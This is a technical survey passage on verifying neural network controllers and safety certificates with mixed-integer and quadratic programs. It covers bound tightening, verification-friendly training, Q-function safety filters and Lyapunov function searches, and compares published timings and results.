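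Sosnin and Tsay tested these methods on neural network controllers for a system with four states. For each network, they computed how far the state could move in a given direction after four time steps. They trained 100 deep networks with six layers of ten neurons each, and 100 wide networks with one layer of 60 neurons. They used Gurobi 10 with a limit of one hour per problem. The table shows average times in seconds.

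| Source of the bounds | Deep: find bounds | Deep: solve | Deep: solved of 100 | Wide: find bounds | Wide: solve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval | 0.03 | 996 | 76 | 0.03 | 63 |
| CROWN | 1.4 | 933 | 73 | 0.5 | 76 |
| α-CROWN | 65 | 572 | 82 | 4.0 | 50 |
| Layer-wise optimisation | 1.7 | 809 | 76 | 0.5 | 65 |
| Linear programs, big-M | 9.4 | 423 | 86 | 3.6 | 44 |
| Linear programs, $P=2$ | 38 | 345 | 86 | 16 | 33 |
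| Linear programs, $P=4$ | 85 | 272 | 96 | 36 | 30 |
| MILPs | 1,126 | 5.7 | 100 | 431 | 7.8 |

The solve times cover only the problems that every method solved, so they understate the benefit of tight bounds on the hardest deep networks. The solver solved all 100 wide problems regardless of which bounds it received.

For a single question about a deep network, linear programs with $P=4$ gave the lowest total time, about 357 seconds. For a wide network, the ordinary big-M linear programs were enough, with a total of 47 seconds. Computing exact bounds with MILPs took longer in both cases, but Sosnin and Tsay point out that the engineer can reuse the bounds for further questions about the same problem. On these averages, the exact bounds would save time from the fourth question onwards for the deep networks and from the nineteenth for the wide ones. Reuse helps with a safety certificate, which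 has several conditions on the same network and input set. It helps less while the engineer is still retraining, because every change in the weights requires new bounds.

Depth explains most of the difference between the two kinds of network. Over four time steps, the program contains several copies of the controller, so a loose bound in an early step loosens all later bounds. In an example with three steps, the exact ranges shrank as the controller brought the state back towards its target, while the ranges from every other method grew. A forward invariance check for a learned Q-function has a similar structure. The state passes through the dynamics and the policy before it reaches the second copy of the Q-network, so the products in that copy will tend to have the widest ranges.

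Tighter bounds usually speed up the solver, but their effect on any one run is hard to predict. They helped less when Sosnin and Tsay also computed the largest difference between each network and the model predictive controller it imitated. Replacing interval bounds with exact ones cut the average solve time for deep networks only from 1,238 to 885 seconds, and Sosnin and Tsay attribute most of the remaining time to the encoding of the controller. For wide networks, α-CROWN gave slightly tighter bounds than interval propagation, but the average solve time was longer, at 2,729 seconds compared with 2,173.

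All these experiments used MILPs, but the same methods can also tighten the ranges of the factors when the condition contains products. The Q-network of Li and colleagues has sixteen outputs that enter products, so 32 MILPs, none containing a product, would give their exact ranges. These ranges determine the error of the McCormick inequalities, so this small amount of extra work is probably worthwhile even if computing exact bounds for all 128 hidden neurons would take too long.

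### Training a network that is easier to verify

Bound tightening finds narrower bounds for a network that is already trained. Engineers can also add a term to the training loss that rewards narrow bounds. Tsay (2026) tests several such terms in *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models*. One penalises the total width of the interval bounds on the hidden neurons. Another penalises the gap, at the training points, between the network's true output and the output that the linear relaxation allows.

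The effect can be very large. The table shows results for networks with five hidden layers of 25 neurons, trained to approximate a standard two-dimensional test function. The solver had up to 1,800 seconds to find each network's minimum. All three penalties have a weight of $10^{-4}$.

| Added to the training loss | Unstable neurons | Relaxation gap | Boxes searched | Solve time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
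| Nothing | 125 | 351 | over 2.3 million | over 1,800 s |
| Bound width | 79 | 0.24 | 1,280 | 1.7 s |
| Relaxation gap | 125 | 0.01 | 693,029 | 582 s |
| Both | 77 | 0.00 | 204 | 0.6 s |

The relaxation-gap penalty alone nearly eliminated the gap, but every neuron remained unstable and the solver still needed almost ten minutes. The bound-width penalty worked much better, reducing both the gap and the number of unstable neurons.

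At this weight, the average error of these five-layer networks over three test functions was 10% to 22% lower with a penalty than without one. At the larger weight of $10^{-2}$, however, the bound-width penalty made the average error 11 times as large, and the combined penalty made it 43 times as large. Training with the bound-width penalty took about 1.4 to 2.5 times as long as ordinary training. The gap penalty made training take about 4.5 to 11 times as long, because it requires solving linear programs at each training step.

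Tsay's networks had two to five inputs and a linear objective. A safety certificate also requires more than a low average error, since a small error near the boundary of the safe set can change the certificate's sign. The method should still help with products, because narrower ranges in the hidden layers also narrow the ranges of the outputs, which are the factors in the McCormick inequalities.

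In *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025) apply the idea directly to conditions with products. Their networks predict how to run an electricity grid at the lowest cost, a problem known as AC optimal power flow. One kind of network predicts the voltage at every bus (node) of the grid. Power is then a sum of products of voltages and currents. Giraud and colleagues bound those products with McCormick inequalities during training and penalise the worst violation the bounds allow.

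Training penalizes the worst-case voltages and currents first and adds the power limits to the loss only after 300 of the 1,000 rounds, because by then the ranges of the factors are narrower and the bounds on their products are tighter. Every 50 rounds, the program recomputes the McCormick inequalities from the latest ranges.

For the largest grid, with 793 buses, the verifier's upper bound on how far generator power could exceed its limit was 3,820 units after ordinary training and 4.66 units after training with the new penalties. The largest violation on 5,000 test cases was almost the same for the two networks, at 0.75 and 0.76 units, so most of the improvement in the guarantee probably came from tighter bounds rather than smaller actual violations. The penalties also lengthened training from 20 to 28 hours and lowered the share of reactive demand that the network matched correctly at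 individual buses from 81.7% to 72.0%.

Giraud and colleagues computed these guarantees with bound propagation and case splitting rather than a mixed-integer solver. They note that adding the grid's physical equations to a mixed-integer formulation often makes it intractable.

### What current solvers accept, and how they choose splits

Gurobi has accepted products of continuous variables in programs with binaries since version 9.0. Liu asked on the company's support forum whether an "optimal" status for such a program certifies a global optimum (*Question on global optimality certification for nonconvex MIQCP (bilinear terms + binaries)*). Gurobi replied that it does, within the solver's tolerances, because the search covers the whole space and keeps a globally valid bound. Before version 11.0, users had to set `NonConvex` to 2, but later versions solve these programs with the default setting.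 Gurobi also recommended finite bounds that are as tight as possible, especially for variables in products, and warned that overly large big-M values weaken the relaxation and can cause numerical problems. The open-source solver SCIP and the commercial solver BARON also handle nonconvex quadratic constraints with integer variables.

The choice of split can change the running time considerably. *Global and Robust Optimization for Non-Convex Quadratic Programs (2025)* describes an established rule that splits the variable with the worst approximation error. If that variable is continuous rather than binary, the solver also needs a split point, which can be anywhere in the variable's range. A common compromise is a point between the middle of the range and the variable's value in the relaxed solution.

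Dey, Han and Wang (2025), in *Extreme Strong Branching for QCQPs*, spend more effort on each branching decision. For every variable, their method tries several split points by repeated halving and solves the linear programs for both sides. It then chooses the variable and point with the largest product of the two improvements in the bound. The trials also tighten the variables' ranges. If a trial shows that the part with $x_i\le\alpha$ contains no solution better than the best one so far, $\alpha$ becomes a new lower bound on $x_i$.

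On 35 problems that all three compared rules could solve, Dey and colleagues' method took 12 seconds on average, compared with 58 for a rule designed for products and 149 for the simpler compromise rule. They chose this type of problem because their method worked especially well on it. They also compared it with Gurobi 12.0.1 on 20 other problems, which fit models of structures to measurements. Starting from a solution that BARON found in one minute, their method solved eight within an hour, while Gurobi solved five.

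None of these problems contained a neural network. In a large network, testing every variable this way would require many linear programs at each split. Testing only the few inputs of a safety function would make more sense, because one good split there can narrow every product at once.

### Timings on networks with quadratic terms

*Global Performance Guarantees for Neural Network Models of AC Power Flow* (Chevalier and Chatzivasileiadis, 2022) studies a verification problem with both ReLUs and products. Its networks take the voltages in a grid as input and predict quantities such as the power entering at each bus. The true power is a quadratic function of the voltages, so finding the largest prediction error requires solving a nonconvex MIQP.

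They gave Gurobi 11.0 the same time as their method, which relaxes the binaries and the quadratic terms together into a semidefinite program. The method then finds violated RLT cuts, adds the most violated ones and solves the program again. It needs only a small fraction of the possible cuts. The smallest grid has 158,404 possible cuts, but in one example, adding 32 cuts over four rounds made about 2,500 others hold automatically.

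Both methods produce valid upper bounds on the prediction error. The last column of the table shows Gurobi's bound divided by the semidefinite one, so a value above 1 means the semidefinite bound was tighter. The figures are averages over five buses in each grid, and the two values in a cell are for active and reactive power.

| Grid | ReLUs | Inputs | Time for each method | Gurobi's bound ÷ semidefinite bound |
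|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 buses | 25 | 27 | 12 s, 12 s | 10.1, 8.5 |
| 57 buses | 50 | 113 | 274 s, 325 s | 3.7, 2.1 |
| 118 buses | 75 | 235 | 773 s, 836 s | 2.2, 0.91 |
| 200 buses | 100 | 399 | 2,297 s, 2,560 s | 949, 273 |

These times are preset limits, so they don't show how long Gurobi would need to finish. But even with only 100 ReLUs, the bound can still be very loose after about 40 minutes when hundreds of continuous inputs appear in the quadratic terms. The number of ReLUs and the number of inputs increase together in these tests, so we can't separate their effects. The tests also used the best-connected buses, whose power depends on the most voltages. A controller with six states would have far fewer inputs than any of these grids.

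Gurobi did much better when the quadratic part was convex. In one test on the 57-bus grid, involving the square of a voltage, it found the exact optimum and ran almost 100 times faster than the semidefinite method. Whether the objective is convex in the direction being tested is therefore worth checking, because convexity lets the solver avoid splitting continuous ranges.

Constraints with products can make the problem even harder to solve. Chevalier and Chatzivasileiadis cite an earlier attempt to find the worst line-flow violation by a neural network for a 39-bus grid. The solver had not closed the optimality gap on this mixed-integer quadratically constrained program (MIQCP) after five hours.

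*Are Transformers More Robust?* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) reports solving times for an MIQCP from a very different network, a transformer. Its attention layers multiply quantities that the network has computed. Liao and colleagues replaced the usual softmax with sparsemax, a piecewise linear function, so that the remaining nonlinear terms were quadratic. The network warned when a car was about to leave its lane, and the researchers looked for the smallest change in the latest sensor readings that would alter its prediction.

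The resulting program had about 2,500 binary variables, 4,000 linear constraints and 700 quadratic ones. Without special preparation, Gurobi 9.5 took an average of 2,367 seconds on five examples and searched 9.3 million boxes. At least two runs hit the time limit of about an hour, so the average would be higher without the limit. Adding interval propagation and tighter bounds on the sparsemax outputs reduced the average to 950 seconds. Searching small changes first and then progressively larger ones reduced it to 223 seconds.

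The progressive search saves time when a counterexample lies close to the starting point, because the solver can stop early. It is less useful for proving safety, because the solver has to search the whole region when there is no counterexample. The improvement from 2,367 to 950 seconds is more relevant to proving safety, although five examples are too few for a reliable estimate.

Some of the products in the transformer could also have been linearised exactly. Sparsemax sorts its inputs, and Liao and colleagues write the sorted list as a matrix of binary variables times the inputs, so each term is a binary variable times a bounded quantity. Linearising these products would still leave an MIQCP, because the products inside the attention layer have two continuous factors.

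None of these studies measures how much of the running time is due to the products. Liao and colleagues also used an MILP to verify a different network, an ordinary ReLU network of similar size, but they do not report its solve times. Chevalier and Chatzivasileiadis compare two methods, but both on the same quadratic problem. Beach and colleagues solved the same problems with linear encodings and with explicit quadratic constraints, but their problems did not involve neural networks.

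An engineer can roughly tell what makes a particular certificate slow to verify by timing the MILPs that compute the exact range of each factor. These contain the same networks and input set as the full problem, but no products. If they take hours, the ReLUs are the main obstacle, and better bounds or a more stable network should come first. If they finish in seconds but the full problem does not, the difficulty lies in the products or in how the condition combines the networks. A reasonable next step is then to split the state space into smaller boxes and recompute the factor ranges in each.

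## Worked case: certifying a learned action-value function

Li and colleagues verified an action-value function $Q(x,u)$ for four small control systems. Their network multiplies two embeddings, so the verifier has to solve a nonconvex MIQCP. They extended the method of Yang and colleagues, which verifies a state-value function $V(x)$ and needs only an MILP.

### A state-value function without products

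For a fixed policy $\pi$, Yang and colleagues give the solver one search for each condition:

$$\text{find }x:\ V(x)\le0,\ h(x)\ge0,\qquad\qquad\text{find }x:\ V(x)\le0,\ V(f(x,\pi(x)))\ge0.$$

Both are MILPs if $V$, $h$, $f$ and $\pi$ are piecewise linear. If the dynamics or the constraint is not piecewise linear, the paper trains a ReLU network to approximate it and uses that network in the program instead. The proof then covers the approximation, not the original system, and the paper leaves this gap to future work. The value network and the dynamics network each have two hidden layers of 32 units. The forward invariance check evaluates $V$ twice and the dynamics once, so it has up to 192 hidden ReLUs, plus a few for the limits on the control.

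Training has three stages.

1. Pre-training fits $V$ to the discounted recursion on randomly sampled states.
2. Adversarial training uses gradients to find batches of counterexamples and adjusts $V$ on them.
3. Verification-guided training calls the MILP solver once the gradient search stops finding anything. If the solver returns a counterexample, the network goes back to adversarial training. If neither program has a solution, $V$ is verified.

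The gradient search tends to stall at the edge of the safe set because the direction that raises $V$ fastest at the next state also raises it at the current state, so the search soon has to stop or leave the set. Yang and colleagues turn the search direction so that it follows the edge. On a unicycle task, this cut fine-tuning time from 3,964 seconds to 175.

To make the MILPs easier, they add a penalty called activation pattern alignment to the pre-training. It disturbs each sampled state slightly and compares a neuron's input before and after, $p$ and $\tilde p$. The penalty for that neuron is

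$$\frac{\min\{p\tilde p,\,0\}}{\min\{p\tilde p,\,-\epsilon\}},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant and training treats the denominator as fixed. The fraction is 0 if the two signs agree and, unless the product is tiny, 1 if they differ. Reducing it pushes $p$ and $\tilde p$ towards the same sign, so nearby states share an on/off pattern and the network has fewer linear pieces.

Yang and colleagues also published a benchmark, Cersyve-9, with nine control tasks. The table shows how long the final, successful proof took with and without the alignment penalty. It also shows the share of safe states that the verified set contains, with and without a second penalty that counteracts shrinkage.

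| Task | States | Dynamics | Proof, no alignment | Proof, with alignment | Safe states found, no second penalty | Safe states found, with second penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double integrator | 2 | linear | 2.1 s | 0.5 s | 90% | 94% |
| Pendulum | 2 | nonlinear | 30 s | 3.9 s | 86% | 96% |
| Unicycle | 3 | nonlinear | 2,598 s | 11.6 s | 67% | 91% |
| Lane keeping | 4 | linear | 202 s | 1.4 s | 65% | 75% |
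| Quadrotor | 4 | nonlinear | timeout | 2.9 s | 87% | 91% |
| Cart-pole | 4 | nonlinear | timeout | 171.5 s | 1% | 40% |
| Point mass | 4 | nonlinear | 1,217 s | 48.2 s | 18% | 59% |
| Robot arm | 6 | linear | 178 s | 5.5 s | 0% | 40% |
| Robot dog | 5 | nonlinear | timeout | 311.9 s | 66% | 87% |

A timeout means that fine-tuning, including its failed verification attempts, took more than two hours. The final proof times exclude fine-tuning and those failed attempts. The robot arm went through 14 failed verification attempts and 854 seconds of fine-tuning before its 5.5-second proof.

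Nonlinear dynamics affect proof time more than the number of states does. The cart-pole has only four states, but its proof takes 30 times as long as the quick proof for the six-state robot arm, because the cart-pole's dynamics network adds linear pieces of its own. The alignment penalty reduced the estimated number of pieces about fivefold in the dynamics networks and fourfold in the value networks. However, weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, gave faster proofs on the double integrator, pendulum and cart-pole, and about equally fast ones on the unicycle. On the quadrotor, the proof took 2.9 seconds with alignment and 141 with weight decay.

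The robot dog example shows why the proof is useful. An earlier team had trained an unverified value network for this robot and used it as a safety filter on the real machine. Yang and colleagues found a starting state that this network scored as safe, even though the trajectory from it ended in a constraint violation. Their verified network scored every state on that trajectory as unsafe.

### Why repeated repair shrinks the safe set

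Both conditions apply only where $V(x)\le0$, so a function that is positive everywhere satisfies them but marks no state as safe.

Fine-tuning can drift towards this outcome. For a state that breaks the constraint, the training loss is $-V(x)$, which falls as $V$ rises. For a state $x$ whose next state $x'$ leaves the set, the loss is $V(x')-V(x)$, which doesn't change if $V$ rises equally everywhere. Neither loss penalizes the network for excluding safe states from the set.

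Yang and colleagues' remedy relies on states just outside the set that enter it in one step. If such a state satisfies $h(x)\le0$, adding it to a valid safe set leaves both conditions true. The second penalty therefore lowers $V$ at sampled states of this kind. During training the current set is not yet valid, so the penalty can add an unsafe state to it, but the solver still has to verify the result.

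The last two columns of the table show how much the penalty matters. Without it, the robot arm's verified set was empty and the cart-pole's contained about 1% of the safe states. Yang and colleagues estimated these percentages by simulation, counting a sampled state as safe if the policy avoided violations from it for 100 steps.

### Why a model-free filter needs $Q(x,u)$

A safety filter sits between a controller and the machine and replaces any control that could lead to danger. A filter that uses a verified $V$ first predicts the next state $f(x,u)$ for the proposed control $u$. If $V(f(x,u))\le0$, the filter applies $u$; otherwise, it applies the policy's control $\pi(x)$.

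This requires a model of the dynamics at every step while the machine is running, which Li and colleagues say can introduce bias and extra computation. *Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter* (2024) adds that existing model-based filters assume the model has a certain form, such as control-affine. A filter based on $Q$ needs no such prediction.

The filter is model-free only when it runs. Verifying it still requires a model because the forward invariance condition contains $f(x,u)$, and the guarantee is only as reliable as that model.

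The two conditions on $Q$ imply safety by the usual induction, applied to state-control pairs. If $Q(x,u)\le0$, then $x$ satisfies the constraint and the next state $x'$ has a control $u'$ with $Q(x',u')\le0$.

Li and colleagues define the filter so that it accepts a control only if $Q(x,u)<0$, but their theorem guarantees only that a control with $Q(x,u)\le0$ exists. If the lowest value of $Q$ at some state is exactly zero, the strict test rejects every control there, so an implementation should accept zero as well.

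### The argument for an inner product

Li and colleagues start from the exact function, $Q(x,u)=\max\{h(x),V(f(x,u))\}$, in the case where $V(f(x,u))$ is the larger term. If the dynamics are $\dot x=f_0(x)+g(x)u$ and one step lasts $\Delta t$, a first-order expansion gives

$$Q(x,u)\approx V(x)+L_fV(x)\,\Delta t+L_gV(x)\,\Delta t\,u,$$

where $L_fV=\nabla V\cdot f_0$ is the rate at which $V$ changes without any control, and $L_gV=\nabla V\cdot g$ is the effect of the control on that rate. The last term multiplies a function of the state by the control. With one control, the whole expression is an inner product:

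$$\big(V+L_fV\,\Delta t,\ \ L_gV\,\Delta t\big)\cdot(1,\ u).$$

The left-hand vector depends only on the state, and the right-hand one on the control. Li and colleagues generalise this to $Q(x,u)=Z_1(x)\cdot Z_2(x,u)$, where each embedding has eight entries and $Z_2$ also takes the state as input.

Other designs use the same structure without learning a single $Q$. At a known state, the approximation is linear in $u$, so a filter can find the nearest acceptable control by solving a small quadratic program. *Deep QP Safety Filter* (Kim and Kim, 2026) builds such a program from two trained networks, one for the safety value and one for its derivatives. The paper proves that the learned value converges to the correct one in an idealised setting, which is weaker than a proof about a particular trained network. *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning* (Yin, Lu and colleagues,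 2026) makes the filter itself an unrolled quadratic-program solver and uses that structure to formally certify lasting safety.

The expansion makes an inner product a natural choice, but it does not show that $Q$ needs one. If $V$, $h$ and $f$ are piecewise linear, then so is $\max\{h(x),V(f(x,u))\}$, and a plain ReLU network can represent it exactly. If $V$ has also passed the checks of Yang and colleagues, this $Q$ needs no further verification:

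- If $Q(x,u)\le0$, then $h(x)\le0$, which is constraint satisfaction.
- It also follows that $V(x')\le0$ at the next state $x'$. The verified conditions on $V$ then give $h(x')\le0$ and $V(f(x',\pi(x')))\le0$. Together these say that $Q(x',\pi(x'))\le0$, which is forward invariance.

Take the earlier one-dimensional system $x_{t+1}=1.2x_t+u_t$, with $h(x)=|x|-2$ and the verified certificate $V(x)=|x|-1$, and let the control range over $[-1,1]$. Then

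$$Q(x,u)=\max\{|x|-2,\ |1.2x+u|-1\}.$$

At $x=0.9$, the filter rejects $u=0$ because $Q=0.08$, and accepts $u=-0.45$ because $Q=-0.37$. Pushing to the right is dangerous on the right side and helpful on the left. The product is meant to capture this interaction, and here two ReLUs capture it by computing $|1.2x+u|$.

This construction puts the model inside $Q$, so the filter is no longer fully model-free. But when the dynamics are linear, $f$ is a matrix that the engineer can merge into the first layer of $V$. Three of the four tasks that Li and colleagues study have linear dynamics.

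### The program that the solver receives

To check constraint satisfaction, Li and colleagues search for a pair $(x,u)$ that $Q$ scores as safe even though $x$ violates the constraint. The table lists the parts of the program. The state branch computes $Z_1$, and the control branch computes $Z_2$.

| Constraint | Purpose |
|---|---|
| $x\in\mathcal X,\ u\in\mathcal U$ | keeps the search within the allowed ranges |
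| state branch input $=x$, control branch input $=(x,u)$ | connects both branches to the same state |
| $p_j=W_jy_{j-1}+b_j$ for every layer $j$ | computes the inputs to the neurons |
| $y=p$ if $\underline p\ge0$, and $y=0$ if $\overline p\le0$ | removes the stable neurons |
| big-M constraints with $\delta\in\{0,1\}$ | encode the unstable neurons |
| $q=Z_1\cdot Z_2$ | multiplies the embeddings, one product per entry |
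| $q\le0$ | selects pairs that $Q$ scores as safe |
| $h(x)>0$ | selects states that break the constraint |

If $h$ is piecewise linear, the program is an ordinary MILP except for the quadratic equation for $q$. Li and colleagues compute the neuron bounds with linear bound propagation and solve the program with Gurobi 11.0.2.

The forward invariance check replaces $h(x)>0$ with $Q(x',u')>0$, which requires a second copy of both branches. It also adds the constraints $x'=f(x,u)$ and $u'=\pi(x')$, where $\pi$ is a trained policy network. The counts below are based on the published layer sizes and exclude the policy and any networks that represent the dynamics or the constraint.

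| Check | Products | Hidden ReLUs |
|---|---|---|
| $V$, constraint satisfaction | 0 | 64 |
| $V$, forward invariance | 0 | 128 |
| $Q$, constraint satisfaction | 8 | 128 |
| $Q$, forward invariance | 16 | 256 |

Each evaluation of $Q$ therefore needs up to 128 binary variables, twice as many as an evaluation of $V$.

The program also needs usable formulas for $h$ and $f$. Three of the four tasks have nonlinear constraints. The circular hazard in the two-dimensional double integrator may cause no difficulty, because a state inside a circle of radius 0.4 satisfies $x_1^2+x_2^2\le0.16$, a convex quadratic constraint that the solver accepts directly. The unicycle is harder because its position changes with the sine and cosine of its heading. Li and colleagues do not explain how they encode these dynamics. If they use a ReLU approximation, as Yang and colleagues do, the verdict on the unicycle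 applies to that approximation.

### Replacing the minimum over the next control

Forward invariance requires that some next control be acceptable, which is the same as

$$\min_{u'\in\mathcal U}Q(x',u')\le0.$$

The search for a counterexample therefore contains another optimisation problem, which a mixed-integer program cannot express directly.

The policy network removes the inner minimization over $u'$. Li and colleagues train $\pi$ to make $Q(x,\pi(x))$ as low as possible and then verify the condition with $u'=\pi(x')$. Although they call this a lower-bound approximation, $Q(x',\pi(x'))$ is an upper bound on the minimum, because no control can give a value below the minimum. The method is therefore sound even if the policy isn't optimal.

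However, the verifier can reject a valid $Q$. Suppose $Q(x',u')=|u'-0.5|-0.2$ at some next state, so every control from 0.3 to 0.7 is acceptable. If the policy chooses 0.25, the value is 0.05, and the solver reports a violation even though $Q$ is correct. Li and colleagues then fine-tune $Q$ on the reported pair, which may shrink the safe set unnecessarily.

The engineer can check such a report with a much smaller program. Once the solver returns $(x,u)$, the next state $x'$ is known, so $Z_1(x')$ is eight fixed numbers and $Q(x',u')$ is linear in the outputs of the control branch. Minimising $Q(x',u')$ over $u'$ is therefore an MILP with at most 64 hidden ReLUs, rather than an MIQCP like the original problem. If the minimum is at most zero, the policy is at fault.

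Before the policy stage, Li and colleagues fine-tune $Q$ with a different estimate, a lower bound on the minimum over $u'$ computed by interval arithmetic. If this bound is positive, no control works and the violation is real. This step therefore produces no false alarms, though it can miss violations.

### Results on the four tasks

The table compares the multiplicative network to a plain ReLU network with two hidden layers of 32 units. It shows the size of each network's safe set after fine-tuning and after verification.

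| Task | Plain, fine-tuned | Plain, verified | Multiplicative, fine-tuned | Multiplicative, verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double integrator | 0.0583 | 0 | 0.7847 | 0.529 |
| 2D double integrator | 0.0380 | 0 | 0.6483 | 0.4720 |
| Unicycle | 0 | 0 | 0.7680 | 0.6900 |
| Robot arm | 0 | 0 | 0.6640 | 0.4957 |

The multiplicative network kept a substantial safe set on every task, and the plain network kept none. Verification still removed between 10% and 33% of the multiplicative network's fine-tuned set. On the double integrator, Li and colleagues found that the verified set was smaller than the true set from a numerical solution.

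These results show that the solver can certify a $Q$-function with 16 products in its hardest check. They are weaker evidence that the products are necessary, because there is only one baseline and the published fine-tuning loss has no term to counteract shrinkage. Yang and colleagues had already seen a plain value network for a robot arm collapse to an empty set without such a term and keep 40% of the safe states with it. A fairer test would add such a term when fine-tuning the plain $Q$-network.

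The size of the networks is also unclear. Li and colleagues report 2,560 learnable parameters for the multiplicative network and 6,144 for the baseline. The 2,560 matches the weights of the later layers,

$$2\,(32\cdot32+32\cdot8)=2{,}560,$$

but leaves out the input layers and all the biases. With those included, the stated layer widths give 2,864 parameters for the double integrator. The baseline would have only 1,217, about a fifth of the reported number. Either the baseline was larger than described or the multiplicative network had more than twice as many parameters, in which case its advantage might come partly from size.

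Other gaps make the results hard to reproduce or compare:

- The paper lists the hardware for its "runtime experiments" but gives no solver times, so nobody can tell from it what the products cost.
- It does not define the size measure. The values can't be compared directly with the percentages for $V$, which are shares of the safe states.
- The text gives fine-tuned sizes of 0.7603 for the unicycle and 0.6313 for the robot arm, slightly below those in the table.
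- The formula in the text applies a ReLU to both embeddings. Their entries would then never be negative, so neither would $Q$, and only pairs with $Q=0$ could count as safe. The numbered program leaves the last layer linear, which is the version to implement.

A coauthor announced in *Paper Accepted at IEEE Control Systems Letters!* that the journal had accepted the work, so the published version may settle some of these points.

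### Repairing a plain ReLU network

In *ShardNet*, Chung and Kousik (2026) challenge the claim that a plain network collapses. They trained a ReLU $Q$-network with one hidden layer of 64 units on the same double integrator and applied their own implementation of the method of Li and colleagues. After 444 fine-tuning iterations, this produced a non-empty verified safe set. They suggest that different training settings may explain the disagreement, since the original paper does not report its settings.

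They then changed how the repair handles a suspected violation of forward invariance.

1. They fix the reported state and control, and minimise $Q$ over the next control with an MILP.
2. If the minimum is positive, the violation is real, and they fine-tune $Q$.
3. If the minimum is at most zero, they leave $Q$ alone. When the report came from the search with the policy network, they train that network further and repeat the search.

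With this check, the method needed 113 iterations and produced a safe set about three times as large. An exact check of forward invariance over all states would require one MILP nested inside another, so the final proof still relies on a policy network. The final search also detects only violations of at least a small $\varepsilon$, so without an extra margin it does not quite prove $Q(x',u')\le0$.

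The comparison may exaggerate the improvement. Chung and Kousik say the interval arithmetic step causes false alarms, but the inequality in Li and colleagues' paper rules them out at that step. If the new implementation used an upper bound on $Q$ there, it was stricter than the original method. The criticism of the policy step is still correct, because that step can raise false alarms in either version.

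If $Q$ is piecewise linear, the set where $Q(x,u)\le0$ is a union of polyhedra, and so is the set of acceptable controls at any given state. ShardNet uses this to build a controller that always projects its output into the acceptable set, so training can improve performance without weakening safety. This construction does not apply to a multiplicative $Q$, because its boundaries are generally curved.

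Chung and Kousik simulated these controllers from 3,000 starting points for ten steps each. With either of the two verified $Q$-networks, no trajectory broke the constraint or left the safe set. With the unverified network, about 20 trajectories (0.667%) broke the constraint.

All this evidence for the plain network comes from a system with two states and one control. Chung and Kousik warn that their method scales poorly with dimension and that fixing one counterexample can create others. They did not test the unicycle or the robot arm, where Li and colleagues' plain network had lost its whole safe set during fine-tuning. They also did not compare their repaired network with a multiplicative one.

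For a small system with piecewise linear dynamics, it makes sense to try the plain network first, with the exact check on counterexamples and a penalty against shrinkage. If the safe set still collapses, the multiplicative network is reasonable to try next. The exact check also works for that network, so an engineer doesn't have to shrink its safe set just because the policy is poor.

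## Verifying Lyapunov and barrier functions

The products in Li and colleagues' Q-network are inside the certificate, whereas those for the Lyapunov and barrier functions below come from the condition that the certificate must satisfy. For a quadratic Lyapunov function, this condition contains squares of the state at two successive steps. For a barrier function in continuous time, it contains the product of the function's gradient and the dynamics. The barrier condition is also difficult to verify because it requires only that some admissible control exists, and because a ReLU network has no gradient at its kinks.

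### Searching for a quadratic Lyapunov function

Chen and colleagues look for a function $L(x)=x^\top Px$ that proves stability for a system with several linear modes and a ReLU controller $\pi$. A learner proposes a matrix $P$, and a verifier looks for the state where $L$ rises most:

$$\begin{aligned}\max_{x}\quad & x_+^\top Px_+-x^\top Px\\ \text{subject to}\quad & x\in\mathcal X,\quad \|x\|_\infty\ge\epsilon,\quad u=\pi(x),\\ & x_+=A_ix+B_iu+c_i\ \text{ in the mode } i \text{ that contains } x.\end{aligned}$$

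The controller and the modes have the mixed-integer encodings described earlier. The condition $\|x\|_\infty\ge\epsilon$ removes a small box around the goal and needs a few extra binary variables to select a coordinate with $|x_i|\ge\epsilon$.

This is a nonconvex MIQP for every positive definite $P$, because the objective's matrix in the variables $(x_+,x)$ has diagonal blocks $P$ and $-P$, and therefore as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones.

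If the maximum is negative, $L$ falls at every state in $\mathcal X$ outside the small box. Otherwise the solver returns a state $x^*$ where $L$ does not fall. With $x^*$ and its successor $x^*_+$ fixed, the requirement

$$x_+^{*\top}Px_+^*-x^{*\top}Px^*\le0$$

is linear in the entries of $P$. It cuts the set of candidate matrices with a flat plane.

Consider the system $x_{1,+}=0.5x_1$, $x_{2,+}=x_1+0.5x_2$ on the square $[-1,1]^2$, with candidates of the form $L=p_1x_1^2+p_2x_2^2$. Suppose the learner starts with $p_1=p_2=\tfrac12$. The largest one-step rise in $L$ is about 0.29, at $x^*=(1,\tfrac23)$, which moves to $(\tfrac12,\tfrac43)$. Requiring that $L$ not rise at $x^*$ gives $-0.75p_1+1.333p_2\le0$, or $p_2\le0.5625p_1$. This cut removes every invalid candidate except those with $p_2=0.5625p_1$. The state $(1,0)$ is also a counterexample to the first candidate, but it gives only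 $p_2\le0.75p_1$. The learner could then propose $p_2/p_1=0.6$ and need another round.

The learner proposes the analytic centre of the remaining set, a point well away from all the cuts and from the limits $0\preceq P\preceq I$. A cut through or near the centre removes a substantial part of the set. If the valid matrices contain a ball of radius $r$, the method needs at most on the order of $n^3/r^2$ rounds for an $n\times n$ matrix. If the cuts remove every candidate matrix, no quadratic Lyapunov function exists for that region. But when no valid matrix exists, the search is not guaranteed to remove every candidate.

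When quadratic functions are too restrictive, Chen and colleagues use

$$L(x)=\begin{bmatrix}x\\x_+\end{bmatrix}^\top P\begin{bmatrix}x\\x_+\end{bmatrix}.$$

This function is piecewise quadratic, with as many pieces as the closed-loop system has, yet $P$ has only $2n$ rows. The verification problem is larger, however, because comparing $L$ at two successive states requires encoding two steps of the system, with a second copy of the controller and the modes.

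They tested both forms on two systems with two states each. One is an unstable double integrator whose controller has three hidden layers of ten units. The other is a pendulum that can hit an elastic wall. It has two modes, and its controller has two hidden layers of twenty units. Both networks imitate a model predictive controller. In the table, "scale" is the size of the searched region relative to a reference region, which for the double integrator is the full region where the original controller works. The counts of binary variables come from the layer sizes and modes and don't include those for the excluded box.

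| System | Function | Scale | Binaries | Rounds | Solver time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double integrator | quadratic | 0.89 | 30 | 10 | 9.8 s |
| Double integrator | piecewise quadratic | 1.00 | 60 | 5 | 51.4 s |
| Pendulum with wall | quadratic | 0.81 | 42 | 10 | 9.9 s |
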